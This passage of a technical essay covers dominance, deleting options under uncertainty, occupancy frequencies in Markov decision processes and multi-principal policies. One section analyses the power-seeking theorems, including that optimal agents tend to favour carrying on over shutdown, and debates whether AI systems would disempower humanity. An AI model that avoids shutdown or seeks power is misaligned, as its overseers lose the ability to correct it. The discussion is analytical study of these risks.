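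A designer can safely delete W, even though W is best when L is certain, because B can take its place. If a mixture is never worse than an option x, then at any belief that makes x best, every option in the mixture ties with x, so any of them can replace it.

Weakly dominated options are best only for beliefs that rule out some state. If a mixture is never worse than x and is better in one state, it has a higher expected payoff at any belief that gives that state positive probability. Game theorists regard giving every state positive probability as a sign of caution, and for a designer who is cautious in this sense, a weakly dominated option is never even tied for best. The benefit of switching can be tiny, however. If the probability of L is 0.999, B's expected advantage over W is 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.0002, and it shrinks towards zero as the probability of L approaches 1. D's expected payoff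 is at least 1/3 below that of the best alternative at every belief.

Conversely, in finite problems, an option that is not weakly dominated is best, possibly tied, for some belief that gives every state positive probability. Conitzer and Sandholm's program for weak dominance leads to a short proof. Among mixtures that do at least as well as x in every state, the program maximises the gain over x, summed over the states. A positive total means that x is weakly dominated. For W, the only mixture that qualifies is B alone, with a total gain of 0.2. For E, only the fair coin qualifies, with a total of 0, and for H, no mixture qualifies.

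For the proof, let the mixture also include x, so that at least one mixture always qualifies. If x is not weakly dominated, the largest total gain is 0. The dual of this program then provides a weight for every state such that no option has a positive weighted gain over x. Each weight is at least 1, because it is the sum of 1 from the objective and a non-negative amount from the constraint for that state. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives a belief that assigns every state positive probability and under which no option has a higher expected value than x.

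In Long's example, M loses 4 relative to U in L and gains 5 in R, so with a weight of 1 on each state its total gain over U is positive. Raising the weight on L to 1.25 brings M's weighted gain over U to 0 and D's to −0.75. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 5/9 on L and 4/9 on R, and at this belief U ties with M for best.

### How large a mixture the designer needs

By Long's bound, a dominated option always has a dominating mixture of no more options than there are states. Linear programming gives another way to see why. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow. At a corner, the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, leaving aside those that only forbid negative weights. With m states, the test has m + 1 such constraints, one for each state and one for the sum of the weights. When x is strictly dominated,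 y is one of the non-zero unknowns, so the mixture contains at most m options. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner and so finds a mixture within the bound without extra work.

Long also gives a proof in the space of payoff vectors, based on Constantin Carathéodory's theorem about how few points are needed to express an average. We can raise a dominating mixture's payoffs until they reach the outer boundary of the payoffs mixtures can achieve. With two states, this boundary consists of line segments, so any point on it is a mixture of at most two options. With three states, it consists of flat polygons, which can be divided into triangles, so three options are enough.

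In Long's example, the bound is two, and a mixture that dominates D needs both rivals, because U gives less than D in R and M gives less than D in L. A table from Etessami's lecture has three states and four options, with payoffs (30, 0, 0), (0, 30, 0), (0, 0, 30) and (5, 5, 5). An equal mixture of the first three gives 10 in every state, so it dominates the fourth. A mixture that leaves out any of the three gives 0 in one state, where the fourth gives 5. Long uses the same pattern to show that the bound cannot be lowered for any number of states. If x has fewer rivals than there are states, the bound is the number of rivals instead.

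Conitzer and Sandholm give several reasons to prefer small mixtures. A small mixture takes less space to write down, and it makes the argument for deleting x easier to follow and accept. If a single option dominates x, the argument also does not depend on the decision maker's attitude to risk.

The linear program finds a mixture within Long's bound, but not necessarily the smallest one. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the smallest is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof starts from the set-cover problem, which here means deciding whether some k groups from a given collection together include every state. For each group they create an option that has value k + 1 in the states of that group and 0 elsewhere, and they test whether a mixture of these options dominates an option that has value 1 everywhere. If k groups include every state, an equal mixture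 of their options has value at least (k + 1)/k in each state, which is more than 1. If the groups in a mixture leave out a state, the mixture has value 0 there and cannot dominate. A fast method for finding the smallest dominating mixture would therefore also solve set cover quickly. For a fixed small k, the designer can run the linear program on every set of k options.

### The deletion procedure

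Testing every option against the full list and then deleting all the failures together can lower the best expected payoff. Suppose the list contains T, B and two copies of H. Each copy of H is redundant because the other has the same payoffs, so this method deletes both. The best expected payoff at p = 0.5 then falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

Cheng and Börgers describe a procedure that deletes one option at a time from a list without duplicates. A designer can use the test above to carry it out as follows.

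1. Where several options have the same payoff in every state, keep one of them.
2. Take the remaining options in any order, and test each against the mixtures of all the others still on the list.
3. If y* is zero or positive, delete the option before testing the next. If y* is negative, keep it.

One pass through the list is enough, because an option with a negative y* is uniquely optimal among the options still on the list and remains so when others are deleted.

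The order of deletion does not affect the final list, but this needs a proof, because an option may be redundant only because of another option that the designer deletes first. Suppose the list contains T, B and two more options, E with payoffs (0.5, 0.5) and F with payoffs (0.75, 0.25). An equal mixture of E and B has the same payoffs as F, and a mixture of 2/3 F and 1/3 T has the same payoffs as E, so each appears to depend on the other. If the designer deletes F first, we can replace F in the mixture for E with half E and half B, which gives 1/3 E, 1/3 B and 1/3 T. Removing E from its own replacement and rescaling the other weights gives half B and half T, which has the same payoffs as E, so E is still redundant and the designer deletes it too. If the designer deletes E first, the same substitution gives 1/4 T and 3/4 B as a replacement for F, so T and B remain in both cases.

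Cheng and Börgers prove the general case with the same substitution. Suppose a mixture with weights λ₁, …, λₙ on x₁, …, xₙ does at least as well as x in every state, and the designer deletes x₁ before testing x. The designer can delete x₁ only because some mixture of the remaining options does at least as well as x₁ in every state. Let its weights be μ₂, …, μₙ on x₂, …, xₙ and μ on x.

Replacing x₁ with this mixture gives weight λᵢ + λ₁μᵢ to each remaining xᵢ and weight c = λ₁μ to x itself. The resulting mixture's payoff is still at least x's in every state. If c is less than 1, we remove x from the mixture and divide the other weights by 1 − c. Let N be the new mixture's payoff in a given state and u be x's payoff there. Then (1 − c)N + cu ≥ u, so N ≥ u. Thus x is still weakly dominated or redundant without x₁.

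The remaining case is c = 1. Then λ₁ and μ are both 1, so in every state x₁ does at least as well as x and x does at least as well as x₁. The two are therefore duplicates, and the first step of the procedure has already removed one of them.

An option that is weakly dominated or redundant at the start therefore remains so until the designer deletes it, and a uniquely optimal option always survives. Whatever order the designer tests the options in, the final list contains exactly the uniquely optimal options from the list without duplicates. This final list is safe because each deletion leaves a best option for every belief. It is also the smallest safe list, since dropping a uniquely optimal option would lower the best expected payoff at some belief. Cheng and Börgers have in mind a decision maker who wants the best choice above all but would also rather keep track of fewer options.

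A designer who deletes only strictly dominated options also gets the same list regardless of the order of deletion, though the list may be longer. For instance, it would include W and E as well as T and B.

The result depends on allowing mixtures of any number of options. Conitzer and Sandholm show that order can matter if the designer accepts only mixtures of at most two, perhaps because they are easier to explain. They give five options for three states: (7, 0, 0), (0, 7, 0), (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1). An equal mixture of the third and fourth gives 1.5 in every state and dominates the fifth. An equal mixture of the first two gives (3.5, 3.5, 0) and dominates the third. If the designer deletes the fifth option and then the third, three options remain. If the designer deletes the third first, only a mixture of three options can dominate the fifth, so the fifth has to stay. Conitzer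 and Sandholm present this as an example of strict dominance, but the third option ties with its mixture in the last state, so it is only weakly dominated. Lowering its payoff there from 0 to −1 makes the dominance strict, and order still matters.

Deleting single options does not remove every poor mixture. If T, B and H are on the list, all three survive, but tossing a fair coin between T and B gives an expected payoff of 0.5 in each state, which is worse than H's 0.7. Etessami therefore advises players to test a mixed strategy before using it. A mixture that solves the linear program is never strictly dominated, because anything better in every state would have given a larger y.

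### Why order can matter in games

In game theory, players often delete weakly dominated strategies in rounds, and the order of deletion can change the outcome. Etessami gives the following game, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Middle | 6, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Bottom | 6, 4 | 4, 4 |

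Bottom weakly dominates both Top and Middle. If we delete Top first, Right weakly dominates Left in what remains. After we delete Left, Bottom beats Middle, and the players end at Bottom and Right, where each gets 4. If we delete Middle first instead, Left weakly dominates Right. After we delete Right, Bottom beats Top, and the players end at Bottom and Left, where the row player gets 6.

The row player's choice is Bottom in both cases. The difference comes from the columns, which are the row player's states. When the row player deletes a row, the column player has fewer possibilities to consider and may then delete a column. This does not happen in the designer's problem, because deleting a policy leaves the list of value functions and environments unchanged. It would happen if the states included other agents' choices and the designer ruled out some of those choices by assuming that those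 agents also delete weakly dominated options.

Repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies gives the same result in any order, even in games. For weak dominance, Conitzer and Sandholm show that deciding whether some order eliminates a given strategy is NP-complete, even with two players and payoffs of only 0 and 1. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that linear programs can test a single strategy for either kind of dominance in polynomial time, but that most other computational questions about dominance are tractable only for the strict kind.

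### When a deletion stays valid

A designer who has shortened the list may later learn more about the environment, think of another policy or lose access to one.

Ruling out states never invalidates a deletion. A mixture that does at least as well as x in every state still does so when there are fewer states. If the designer rules out R, W ties with B instead of being weakly dominated by it, but the designer still does not need W. Excluding some beliefs without ruling out any state does not invalidate a deletion either. Either change may allow further deletions. Once the designer rules out R, for example, U is the only one of Long's options worth keeping.

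Adding options is also safe, because the mixture that justified the deletion is still available. *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (2020) takes it as an axiom of coherent choice that an option rejected from a set is still rejected when more options are added. A new option can, however, justify deleting a policy that had survived. If a policy that yields (5, 5) is added to Long's example, it weakly dominates M, which yields (2, 5), so the designer can delete M, and D stays deleted.

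Discovering a new state can undo a deletion, because the old mixture may do badly in it. Suppose the designer of Long's example discovers a third state, in which D has a payoff of 1 and U and M have payoffs of 0. D is then the best choice for anyone certain of that state, so the designer has to restore it. In other cases, the deletion remains justified by a different mixture. Suppose instead that the payoffs in the third state are 4 for U, 1 for M and 2 for D. The mixture with weight 1/3 on U only ties with D in that state, but a mixture with weight 0.36 on U beats D by 0.44, 0.2 and 0.08 in the three states, so D remains strictly dominated. The designer should therefore repeat the test rather than only check the old mixture.

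A new column needs no test if it is a weighted average of existing columns, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Dominance in the existing columns carries over to such averages, just as it carries over to beliefs. If a designer has tested policies against two value functions, adding a compromise that averages the two doesn't change which policies can be deleted.

Losing an option can also undo a deletion. If U becomes unavailable, M is the only alternative to D, and D is better whenever the probability of L is above 2/3. The designer can prepare for this by recording, for each deleted option, a mixture of surviving options that does at least as well in every state. Such a mixture always exists, and the designer can find it by testing the deleted option against the final list. When a surviving option becomes unavailable, a deletion still holds if its recorded mixture doesn't include that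 option. The designer restores the other deleted options and runs the procedure again.

Finally, the deletion may fail if the designer changes how payoffs translate into utility. With the square-root utility used earlier, the option paying 0.4 in both states is best when the probability of either state is between about 0.37 and 0.63. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *How to Make an Action Attractive*, use the same payoffs to show that a risk-averse person may choose an option that a risk-neutral person never would. Square-root utility also makes D the best choice in Long's example when the probability of L is between about 0.61 and 0.71. A deletion justified by a single dominating option does not have this problem, because any increasing transformation of the payoffs preserves the order of the two options in every state.

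## Policies that act over many steps

The dominance tests start from a table of payoffs. When an agent acts repeatedly, the designer first has to work out what each policy would earn, and there may be too many policies to list. In a known environment, the designer can handle both problems by recording how often each policy takes each action.

### Occupancy frequencies

A Markov decision process with finitely many situations and actions gives a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, where s now stands for a situation and not a state of the payoff table. The process also specifies the probability of starting in each situation. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces later rewards, so a reward t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ.

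A policy is *memoryless* if it chooses actions based only on the current situation, and *deterministic* if it never randomises. For any single known model and reward function, at least one memoryless deterministic policy is optimal, so the designer can begin with those policies.

In a simple example, an agent is in situation 1 or 2 and at each step can stay or move to the other. It is equally likely to start in either, and γ is 1/2. The table gives the *occupancy frequencies* of the four memoryless deterministic policies. A policy's occupancy frequencies are the expected numbers of times it takes each action in each situation, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ.

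| Policy | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Settle in 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Settle in 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Always move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Settle in 1" stays in 1 and moves out of 2. If the agent starts in 1, it stays there at every step, which gives staying in 1 a count of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If it starts in 2, it moves at the first step and stays in 1 after that, which gives a count of 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. The average count for staying in 1 is 1.5. Every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), here 2, because the agent takes exactly one action per step.

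The value of a policy is the inner product of its frequencies f and the reward r, meaning the sum of each frequency times the matching reward:

value = f · r = Σ f(s, a) r(s, a).

The inner product equals the discounted total because it sums the same rewards, grouped by state-action pair instead of by step. If the reward is 4 for staying in 1, −1 for moving from 2 and 0 for everything else, "settle in 1" has a value of 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 5.5.

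We can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its frequencies, and each reward function as a direction. The best policy for a reward function is the point furthest in that direction. With candidate reward functions r₁, …, rₘ, a policy with frequencies f has the payoff vector (f · r₁, …, f · rₘ). Its expected payoff under a belief is the dot product of f and the average reward function, weighted by that belief, so the equivalence theorem applies without change. Regan and Boutilier allow infinitely many feasible reward functions, in a set bounded by finitely many linear constraints. Every function in the set is a weighted average of its corners, so the designer needs only one column per corner.

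A mixture of policies averages their frequencies. Choosing between the two settling policies with a fair coin gives the frequencies 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25, the same as a memoryless policy that stays with probability 0.75 in both situations. We find this policy by dividing the frequency of each action in a situation by the total for that situation. The probability is 0.75, not 0.5, because "settle in 1" accounts for three quarters of the mixture's visits to situation 1. In a single known model, a memoryless policy that randomises at each step can match the frequencies of any mixture chosen by a coin toss at the start.

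Frequencies also let the designer test a policy without listing its rivals. Let β(s′) be the probability of starting in situation s′ and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving there from s after action a. Non-negative numbers f(s, a) are the frequencies of some policy exactly when every situation s′ satisfies

Σₐ f(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s, a),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of situation and action. Visits to s′ come either from starting there or from arriving there a step later.

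To test a policy x, the designer replaces the mixture weights in the earlier linear program with these frequencies. The designer then solves for the largest y such that f · r exceeds x's payoff by at least y for every candidate reward function. With 7 situations and 5 actions, the program has 36 unknowns, whereas a mixture over all memoryless deterministic policies would need 78,125 weights. The largest y is never negative, because the frequencies can be those of x itself. If it is positive, x is strictly dominated, but if it is 0, the test does not show whether x is uniquely optimal or only tied.

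### When every policy survives

Suppose there are 7 situations and 5 actions, the agent may start in any situation, and the designer has no idea which actions deserve reward. Take 35 candidate reward functions, one for each pair of situation and action, where each function gives a reward of 1 for its own pair and 0 for the others. Each entry in the payoff table is then the frequency of one pair under one policy.

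Any memoryless deterministic policy is optimal under the belief that gives probability 1/7 to each of the seven pairs it uses. Under this belief, the expected reward is 1/7 at each step where the agent acts as the policy prescribes and 0 at every other step, so following the policy earns the maximum of 1/7 at every step. A policy with different frequencies must sometimes take another action, so it earns less. This includes every other deterministic policy, because it chooses differently in at least one situation and the agent may start in that situation.

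The chosen policy is therefore uniquely optimal, and no mixture of the others matches it. Geometrically, it is a corner of the set of feasible frequencies. The same argument applies to every policy, so none of the 5⁷ = 78,125 policies can be discarded. With 14 situations, there would be about 6.1 billion.

Adding reward functions cannot make deletion easier, because a dominating policy must do at least as well as the other policy under every function. If the reward is unrestricted, every function r has an opposite, −r, and any advantage under r is an equal disadvantage under −r. Strict and weak dominance are then impossible, so the designer can delete only redundant policies, and none of these 78,125 policies is redundant.

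The assumption about starting probabilities rules out duplicates. If the agent in the two-situation example instead always starts in 1, "always stay" and "settle in 1" have the same frequencies, because neither policy ever takes the agent to 2. The designer keeps one of the two, and the three remaining lists of frequencies are all corners by the same argument. Regan and Boutilier tested randomly generated problems with 5 actions and up to 7 situations, but with one starting situation and a limited interval for each reward, so 78,125 is an upper limit for those problems.

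### Restricting the reward

Deletion becomes possible when fewer unknown numbers determine the reward. Suppose the reward is θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a), where the designer knows the features φ but not the weights θ. A policy's value is then θ₁F₁ + … + θ_dF_d, where Fₖ is the expected discounted total of feature k under the policy. Each policy is now a point in d dimensions, however many situations there are, and points that were corners in the larger space can end up inside the set or on one of its edges.

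In the two-situation example, suppose the reward depends on the situation and not on the action. Only total visits matter:

| Policy | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 1 |
| Settle in 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Settle in 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always move | 1 | 1 |

"Always stay" and "always move" are now duplicates, and choosing between the two settling policies with a fair coin flip reproduces both. The designer can therefore delete "always stay" and "always move" and keep the two settling policies. If the designer also knows that situation 1 is worth at least as much as situation 2, then "settle in 1" is never worse than "settle in 2", and the designer can keep only "settle in 1".

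Regan and Boutilier point out that many practical rewards have this structure, because they depend on a few attributes and often just add them up. In their experiments, the number of surviving policies depended far more on the reward dimension than on the number of situations.

Their search procedure, πWitness, finds the survivors without listing every policy:

1. Begin with a policy that is optimal for any one feasible reward function.
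2. Take a policy on the list and change its first action in one situation, following the original policy from then on.
3. Use a linear program to look for a feasible reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list.
4. If there is one, add the optimal policy for that reward function and search again. If there is none, try the next change.

The search ends when no one-action change to a listed policy gives a policy that beats the whole list under some feasible reward function. It cannot end too early. Suppose the list lacks an optimal policy for some feasible reward function. By a standard result, changing one action in the best listed policy for that function improves it, so the changed policy beats the whole list. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of policies found, so πWitness is useful when few policies survive and slows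 down as that number grows.

### Uncertain environments

If the environment is uncertain too, a policy has a separate list of frequencies in each model. Its expected payoff is still linear in a belief over whole models, because it is the average of the policy's payoffs in each model, weighted by that belief. The expected payoff is not linear in the transition probabilities inside a model.

Suppose the designer must choose one of two machines or take a payment of 5. Each machine pays 1 per step until it breaks down for good. The first keeps working from one step to the next with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the first machine is worth 1/(1 − 0.9p).

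| Option | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1 | 1.82 | 10 |
| Second machine | 10 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Payment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fair coin between the machines | 5.5 | 1.82 | 5.5 |

A designer who checked only p = 0 and p = 1 would delete the payment, although it is by far the best choice when p is 0.5. Giving p = 0 and p = 1 a probability of one half each is different from believing that p is 0.5. In the first case the machine either lasts for ever or fails after one step, with an average value of 5.5, and in the second it may fail at any step. Turner and colleagues write the values of a policy as (I − γT)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix and T contains the transition probabilities. The matrix inverse makes the values nonlinear in T. A designer who knows only a range for p must therefore consider infinitely many columns, and cannot replace them with the columns for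 the two ends of the range.

Uncertainty about the model also changes what a randomised policy can achieve. Suppose an agent must enter a two-letter code made up of *a*s and *b*s, and a wrong letter ends the attempt. The code is *aa* in the first model and *bb* in the second, and entering it correctly earns a reward of 1. If the agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between always entering *a* and always entering *b*, its expected reward is 0.5 in each model.

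No memoryless policy does as well. A memoryless policy that enters *a* with probability x at the first digit and z at the second earns xz in the first model and (1 − x)(1 − z) in the second. The square root of xz is at most the average of x and z, and the square root of (1 − x)(1 − z) is at most 1 minus that average. The two roots therefore sum to at most 1, so the policy cannot earn more than 1/4 in both models. A randomised memoryless policy can match the coin in either model alone, but not in both.

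An agent that remembers its first digit can match the coin by choosing that digit at random and repeating it. The coin dominates an option that yields 0.4 in both models, but no memoryless policy does. A designer who can choose only memoryless policies may still discard that option, just as the designer in the opening example can discard M without tossing a coin.

Memory also lets the agent learn which model it is in, as in Grand-Clément's example, where the best policies switch action after a failure. But it greatly increases the number of policies. With 7 situations and 5 actions, a deterministic policy for just two steps specifies an action for each of the 7 opening situations and each of the 49 sequences of two situations. This allows 5⁵⁶ policies, or about 10³⁹. The number of policies is finite for any fixed number of steps, so the theorem still holds, but it is infinite when there is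 no last step.

### Counting the rewards that favour an action

Turner and colleagues use the geometry of frequencies to study what optimal agents tend to do. They attach rewards to situations, so they describe a policy by how often it visits each situation, which they call its *visit distribution*. A visit distribution is non-dominated if it is uniquely optimal for some reward function and discount factor. They prove that, for any reward function, discarding all the other visit distributions does not lower the best achievable value.

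In the paper's running example, an agent goes left or right at a fork. If it goes right, it can reach two situations and either stay in one or alternate between them. Alternating is never uniquely optimal, for the same reason that "always move" was redundant once the reward depended only on the situation. Going left offers similar choices, but fewer.

They then ask how many reward functions make each action optimal. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, they compare each one with its *orbit*, the set of all functions that result from reassigning the same rewards among the situations. They say an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative.

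Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on and then choose one of three other situations, and that it stays for ever in the one it reaches. If the agent maximises average reward over an unlimited future, only the reward in that final situation matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final situations. Shutdown has the largest reward in 6 of them, so carrying on is optimal in the other 18.

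For discount factors below 1, Turner and colleagues require a closer match between the two actions. Everything the agent can do after one action must have a counterpart after the other. Specifically, swapping pairs of situations must turn the set of visit distributions available after the first action into part of the set available after the second. In the fork example, swapping each left-hand situation with its counterpart on the right turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Since the swap turns different functions into different functions, those that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right.

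Exact symmetries of this kind are rare, but the result for average reward applies more widely because its proof compares only the long-run patterns of visits that each action allows. It implies that optimal agents tend not to end up in any particular situation they could remain in for ever, if others are available. In Turner and colleagues' example from the video game Pac-Man, if going left means immediate death, most reward functions over the game's situations favour going elsewhere, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

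Dominance alone gives no reason to discard the shutdown policy in these examples, because a reward function that gives reward only for being switched off makes that policy uniquely optimal. By the counting result, relatively few reward functions do this, but the dominance theorem concerns whether any does. A designer whose belief is concentrated on those few would be wrong to discard the policy.

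Turner and colleagues measure an agent's *power* in a situation by the best value it could achieve from there, averaged over reward functions and leaving out the reward for the situation itself. An action that brings more power can still be suboptimal for most reward functions. In their counterexample, one action leads towards three final situations and another leads more directly to two of them. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so the first action brings more power. But it takes longer to reach the two shared situations, so it is optimal only when the third situation is the best, which has probability 1/3.

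The theorems cover optimal policies in finite processes that the agent observes fully. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect the main conclusions to carry over because reinforcement learning research aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. They also define a version of power that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. By this measure, an agent has little power in a situation with two rewarding exits hidden among an astronomical number of actions if it has not found them. But they do not prove that the tendencies hold for such agents.

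The counts also depend on how the modeller describes situations. Suppose that after shutdown the agent can still press one of three buttons that do nothing, and the description records which one it pressed. Shutdown now leads to three final situations, as carrying on does, and neither action is optimal for more reward functions than the other. One can answer that hardly anybody would reward pressing one useless button over another, and if the reward must ignore the record, the count is again 18 to 6. But this answer relies on an assumption about which reward functions are plausible, and the counting was meant to avoid such assumptions.

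In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would serve many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. The argument that AI systems will disempower humanity requires the third claim, and he concludes that the power-seeking theorems do not establish it.

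Turner and colleagues had already said that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they do not yet understand when seeking power would disempower others. In their model, a scruple about robbery would be part of the reward function, so an optimal agent would act on it. The dispute is then about which reward functions AI systems will have. Counting every reassignment of rewards equally does not settle that, as Turner and colleagues accept when they note that designers try to specify good reward functions. They add that it may be hard to specify a reward function without bad incentives to seek power, but their theorems do not show whether it is.

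### Principals who disagree about facts

When the columns of the payoff table stand for people, those people may disagree about facts as well as values. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study a machine that acts for several such people, whom they call principals. Each principal judges a policy by their own utility function and their own model of the environment.

In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. The robot sees the cake before dividing it, so a deterministic policy assigns one of the three divisions to each colour, which gives nine possible policies.

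| If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Best when Alice's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 0.95 |
| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 0.05 |
| Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 | none |

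The third policy amounts to a bet on the colour. It strictly dominates an even split and the three policies missing from the table, which give Alice and Bob (21, 2), (2, 21) and (3, 3). Both principals prefer the bet because each expects to win it.

If the robot compares whole policies before it sees the cake, the bet maximises the equally weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. If it applies equal weights only after seeing the cake, it always splits the cake in half. Other fixed weights would not make it follow the bet either. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake, and anywhere in between they split it evenly. Even if the robot can break ties at 1/3 or 2/3 either way, one principal's expected utility is below 27.

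Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to shift the weights. After each history, it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × Alice's expected utility + w₂ × P₂(observations) × Bob's expected utility.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob assigned to the observations given the robot's actions, and each expected utility is calculated from that principal's own model. If the starting weights are 0.5 each, observing a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. If a second observation had the same two likelihoods, the weights would become about 0.99 and 0.01.

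The proof combines the principals' models into one larger model, in which an initial coin toss with probabilities w₁ and w₂ decides whose model is true. Optimal behaviour in the combined model weights each possibility by how well it predicted the observations, as Bayes' rule does. A designer who links values to environments learns about values when one environment predicts the observations better. With Alice and Bob, the robot uses the same weighting to settle a bet between them, and they learn nothing about whose interests matter more.

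If the two principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights stay fixed. This special case is the economist John Harsanyi's theorem, which Critch and Russell generalise. Their version needs a small correction because it allows a weight of zero. A policy that is best when all the weight is on one principal can still be weakly dominated, like W in the opening table. Requiring every weight to be positive removes the problem, by the earlier result on weak dominance.

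The result assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they choose the policy before the observations arrive. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and has a strong reason to renegotiate. Critch and Russell say that such a contract works only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. The contract also shifts influence away from people who predict badly, even on questions unrelated to what they need. Both principals accept this in advance only because each expects the other to be wrong.

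### Sequences of actions that no information could justify

A run of the agent records what it did, but not what it would have done if it had observed something else. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* shows why dominance between runs can mislead. A chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. The completed project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing otherwise.

| Sequence of actions | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
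|---|---|---|
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |
| Invest, then pull back | −1 | −1 |
| Invest twice | 2 | −2 |

As a fixed plan, investing and then withdrawing is strictly dominated, because it is worse than not investing in either state. But a sensible executive may well end up doing it if conditions become known after the first round. The policy "invest, and continue only if conditions are good" yields 2 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, so it beats not investing whenever the probability of good conditions is above 1/3. When conditions turn out to be bad, an observer sees the executive invest and then withdraw.

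The paper considers an observer who knows the payoffs and sees one sequence of actions, but does not know what the decision maker believed or learned. A sequence is *rationalisable* if, for some initial belief and some arrival of information, an optimal strategy would produce it with positive probability. To show that a sequence is not rationalisable, the observer needs a *deviation rule*, which replaces each sequence with another or with a lottery over several. The rule may use only past actions, so two sequences that begin with the same action must have that action replaced in the same way.

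A deviation rule *truly dominates* a sequence if it raises that sequence's payoff in every state and doesn't lower any other sequence's payoff in any state. By the main theorem, a sequence is not rationalisable exactly when some deviation rule truly dominates it. With a single step, this reduces to the equivalence theorem. In the executive's case, a rule that replaces the first investment with staying out must also do so in "invest twice", which lowers that sequence's payoff by 2 in the good state. No rule truly dominates pulling back, so it remains rationalisable.

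Some sequences do fail the test. A firm must adopt technology X or Y, and the better one pays 5 while the other pays 3. The firm can also wait one period before adopting, which multiplies its payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Waiting pays at most 5δ and adopting X at once pays at least 3, so waiting is always worse if δ is below 3/5. Choosing between X and Y by a fair coin flip has an expected payoff of 4 whichever is better, which rules out waiting for every δ below 4/5. At 4/5 or above, waiting is optimal for a firm that thinks X and Y are equally likely to be better and expects to learn which one is. Between 3/5 and 4/5, ruling out waiting requires a mixture, just as eliminating M did.

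An observer who sees many similar firms can conclude more. Suppose a share g of firms invest and then pull back, losing 1 each. The other firms gain at most 2 each, so the average payoff is at most 2(1 − g) − g. This is negative if g exceeds 2/3, and the firms would then do better on average by never investing. A share above 2/3 would therefore be evidence against the assumption that the firms maximise expected payoffs with correct beliefs about the information they receive.

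The theorem assumes that the information an agent receives does not depend on its actions, which excludes agents that experiment to learn. According to the paper, Miltiadis Makris and Ludovic Renou extended the theorem on single sequences to cover such agents. A designer would compare and delete whole policies, including their responses to observations that may never occur.

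## Infinite sets of values, states or options

A designer's uncertainty often covers a continuous range. The chance that a machine keeps working can be any number between 0 and 1, and a utility function for money can curve in infinitely many ways. There can also be infinitely many options, as when policies have memory and the problem has no last step. The equivalence theorem still holds for many of these problems, though parts of it need extra conditions. With infinitely many options, deleting dominated ones can be unsafe even where the theorem holds.

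The finite results relied on four properties:

- *Linear payoffs.* The expected payoff at an average of two beliefs is the average of the expected payoffs at each.
- *A convex set of beliefs.* If the designer permits two beliefs, the designer also permits every average of them.
- *Compactness.* Every sequence of beliefs has a subsequence that approaches a belief in the set. In finite dimensions, this means that the set is closed and bounded.
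- *Finite dimension.* A finite list of numbers describes each belief.

In Fishburn's proof, linearity and convexity make the set of advantages over x convex, and compactness keeps that set a positive distance from the non-positive orthant. Finite dimension matters for the result about beliefs that give every state positive probability.

### Payoffs that are not linear in the unknown quantity

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task and earns 1 if at least one succeeds. It has two tools and must use the same one both times. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − p with the first tool and p with the second tool. As a third option, the agent can earn 0.6 for certain.

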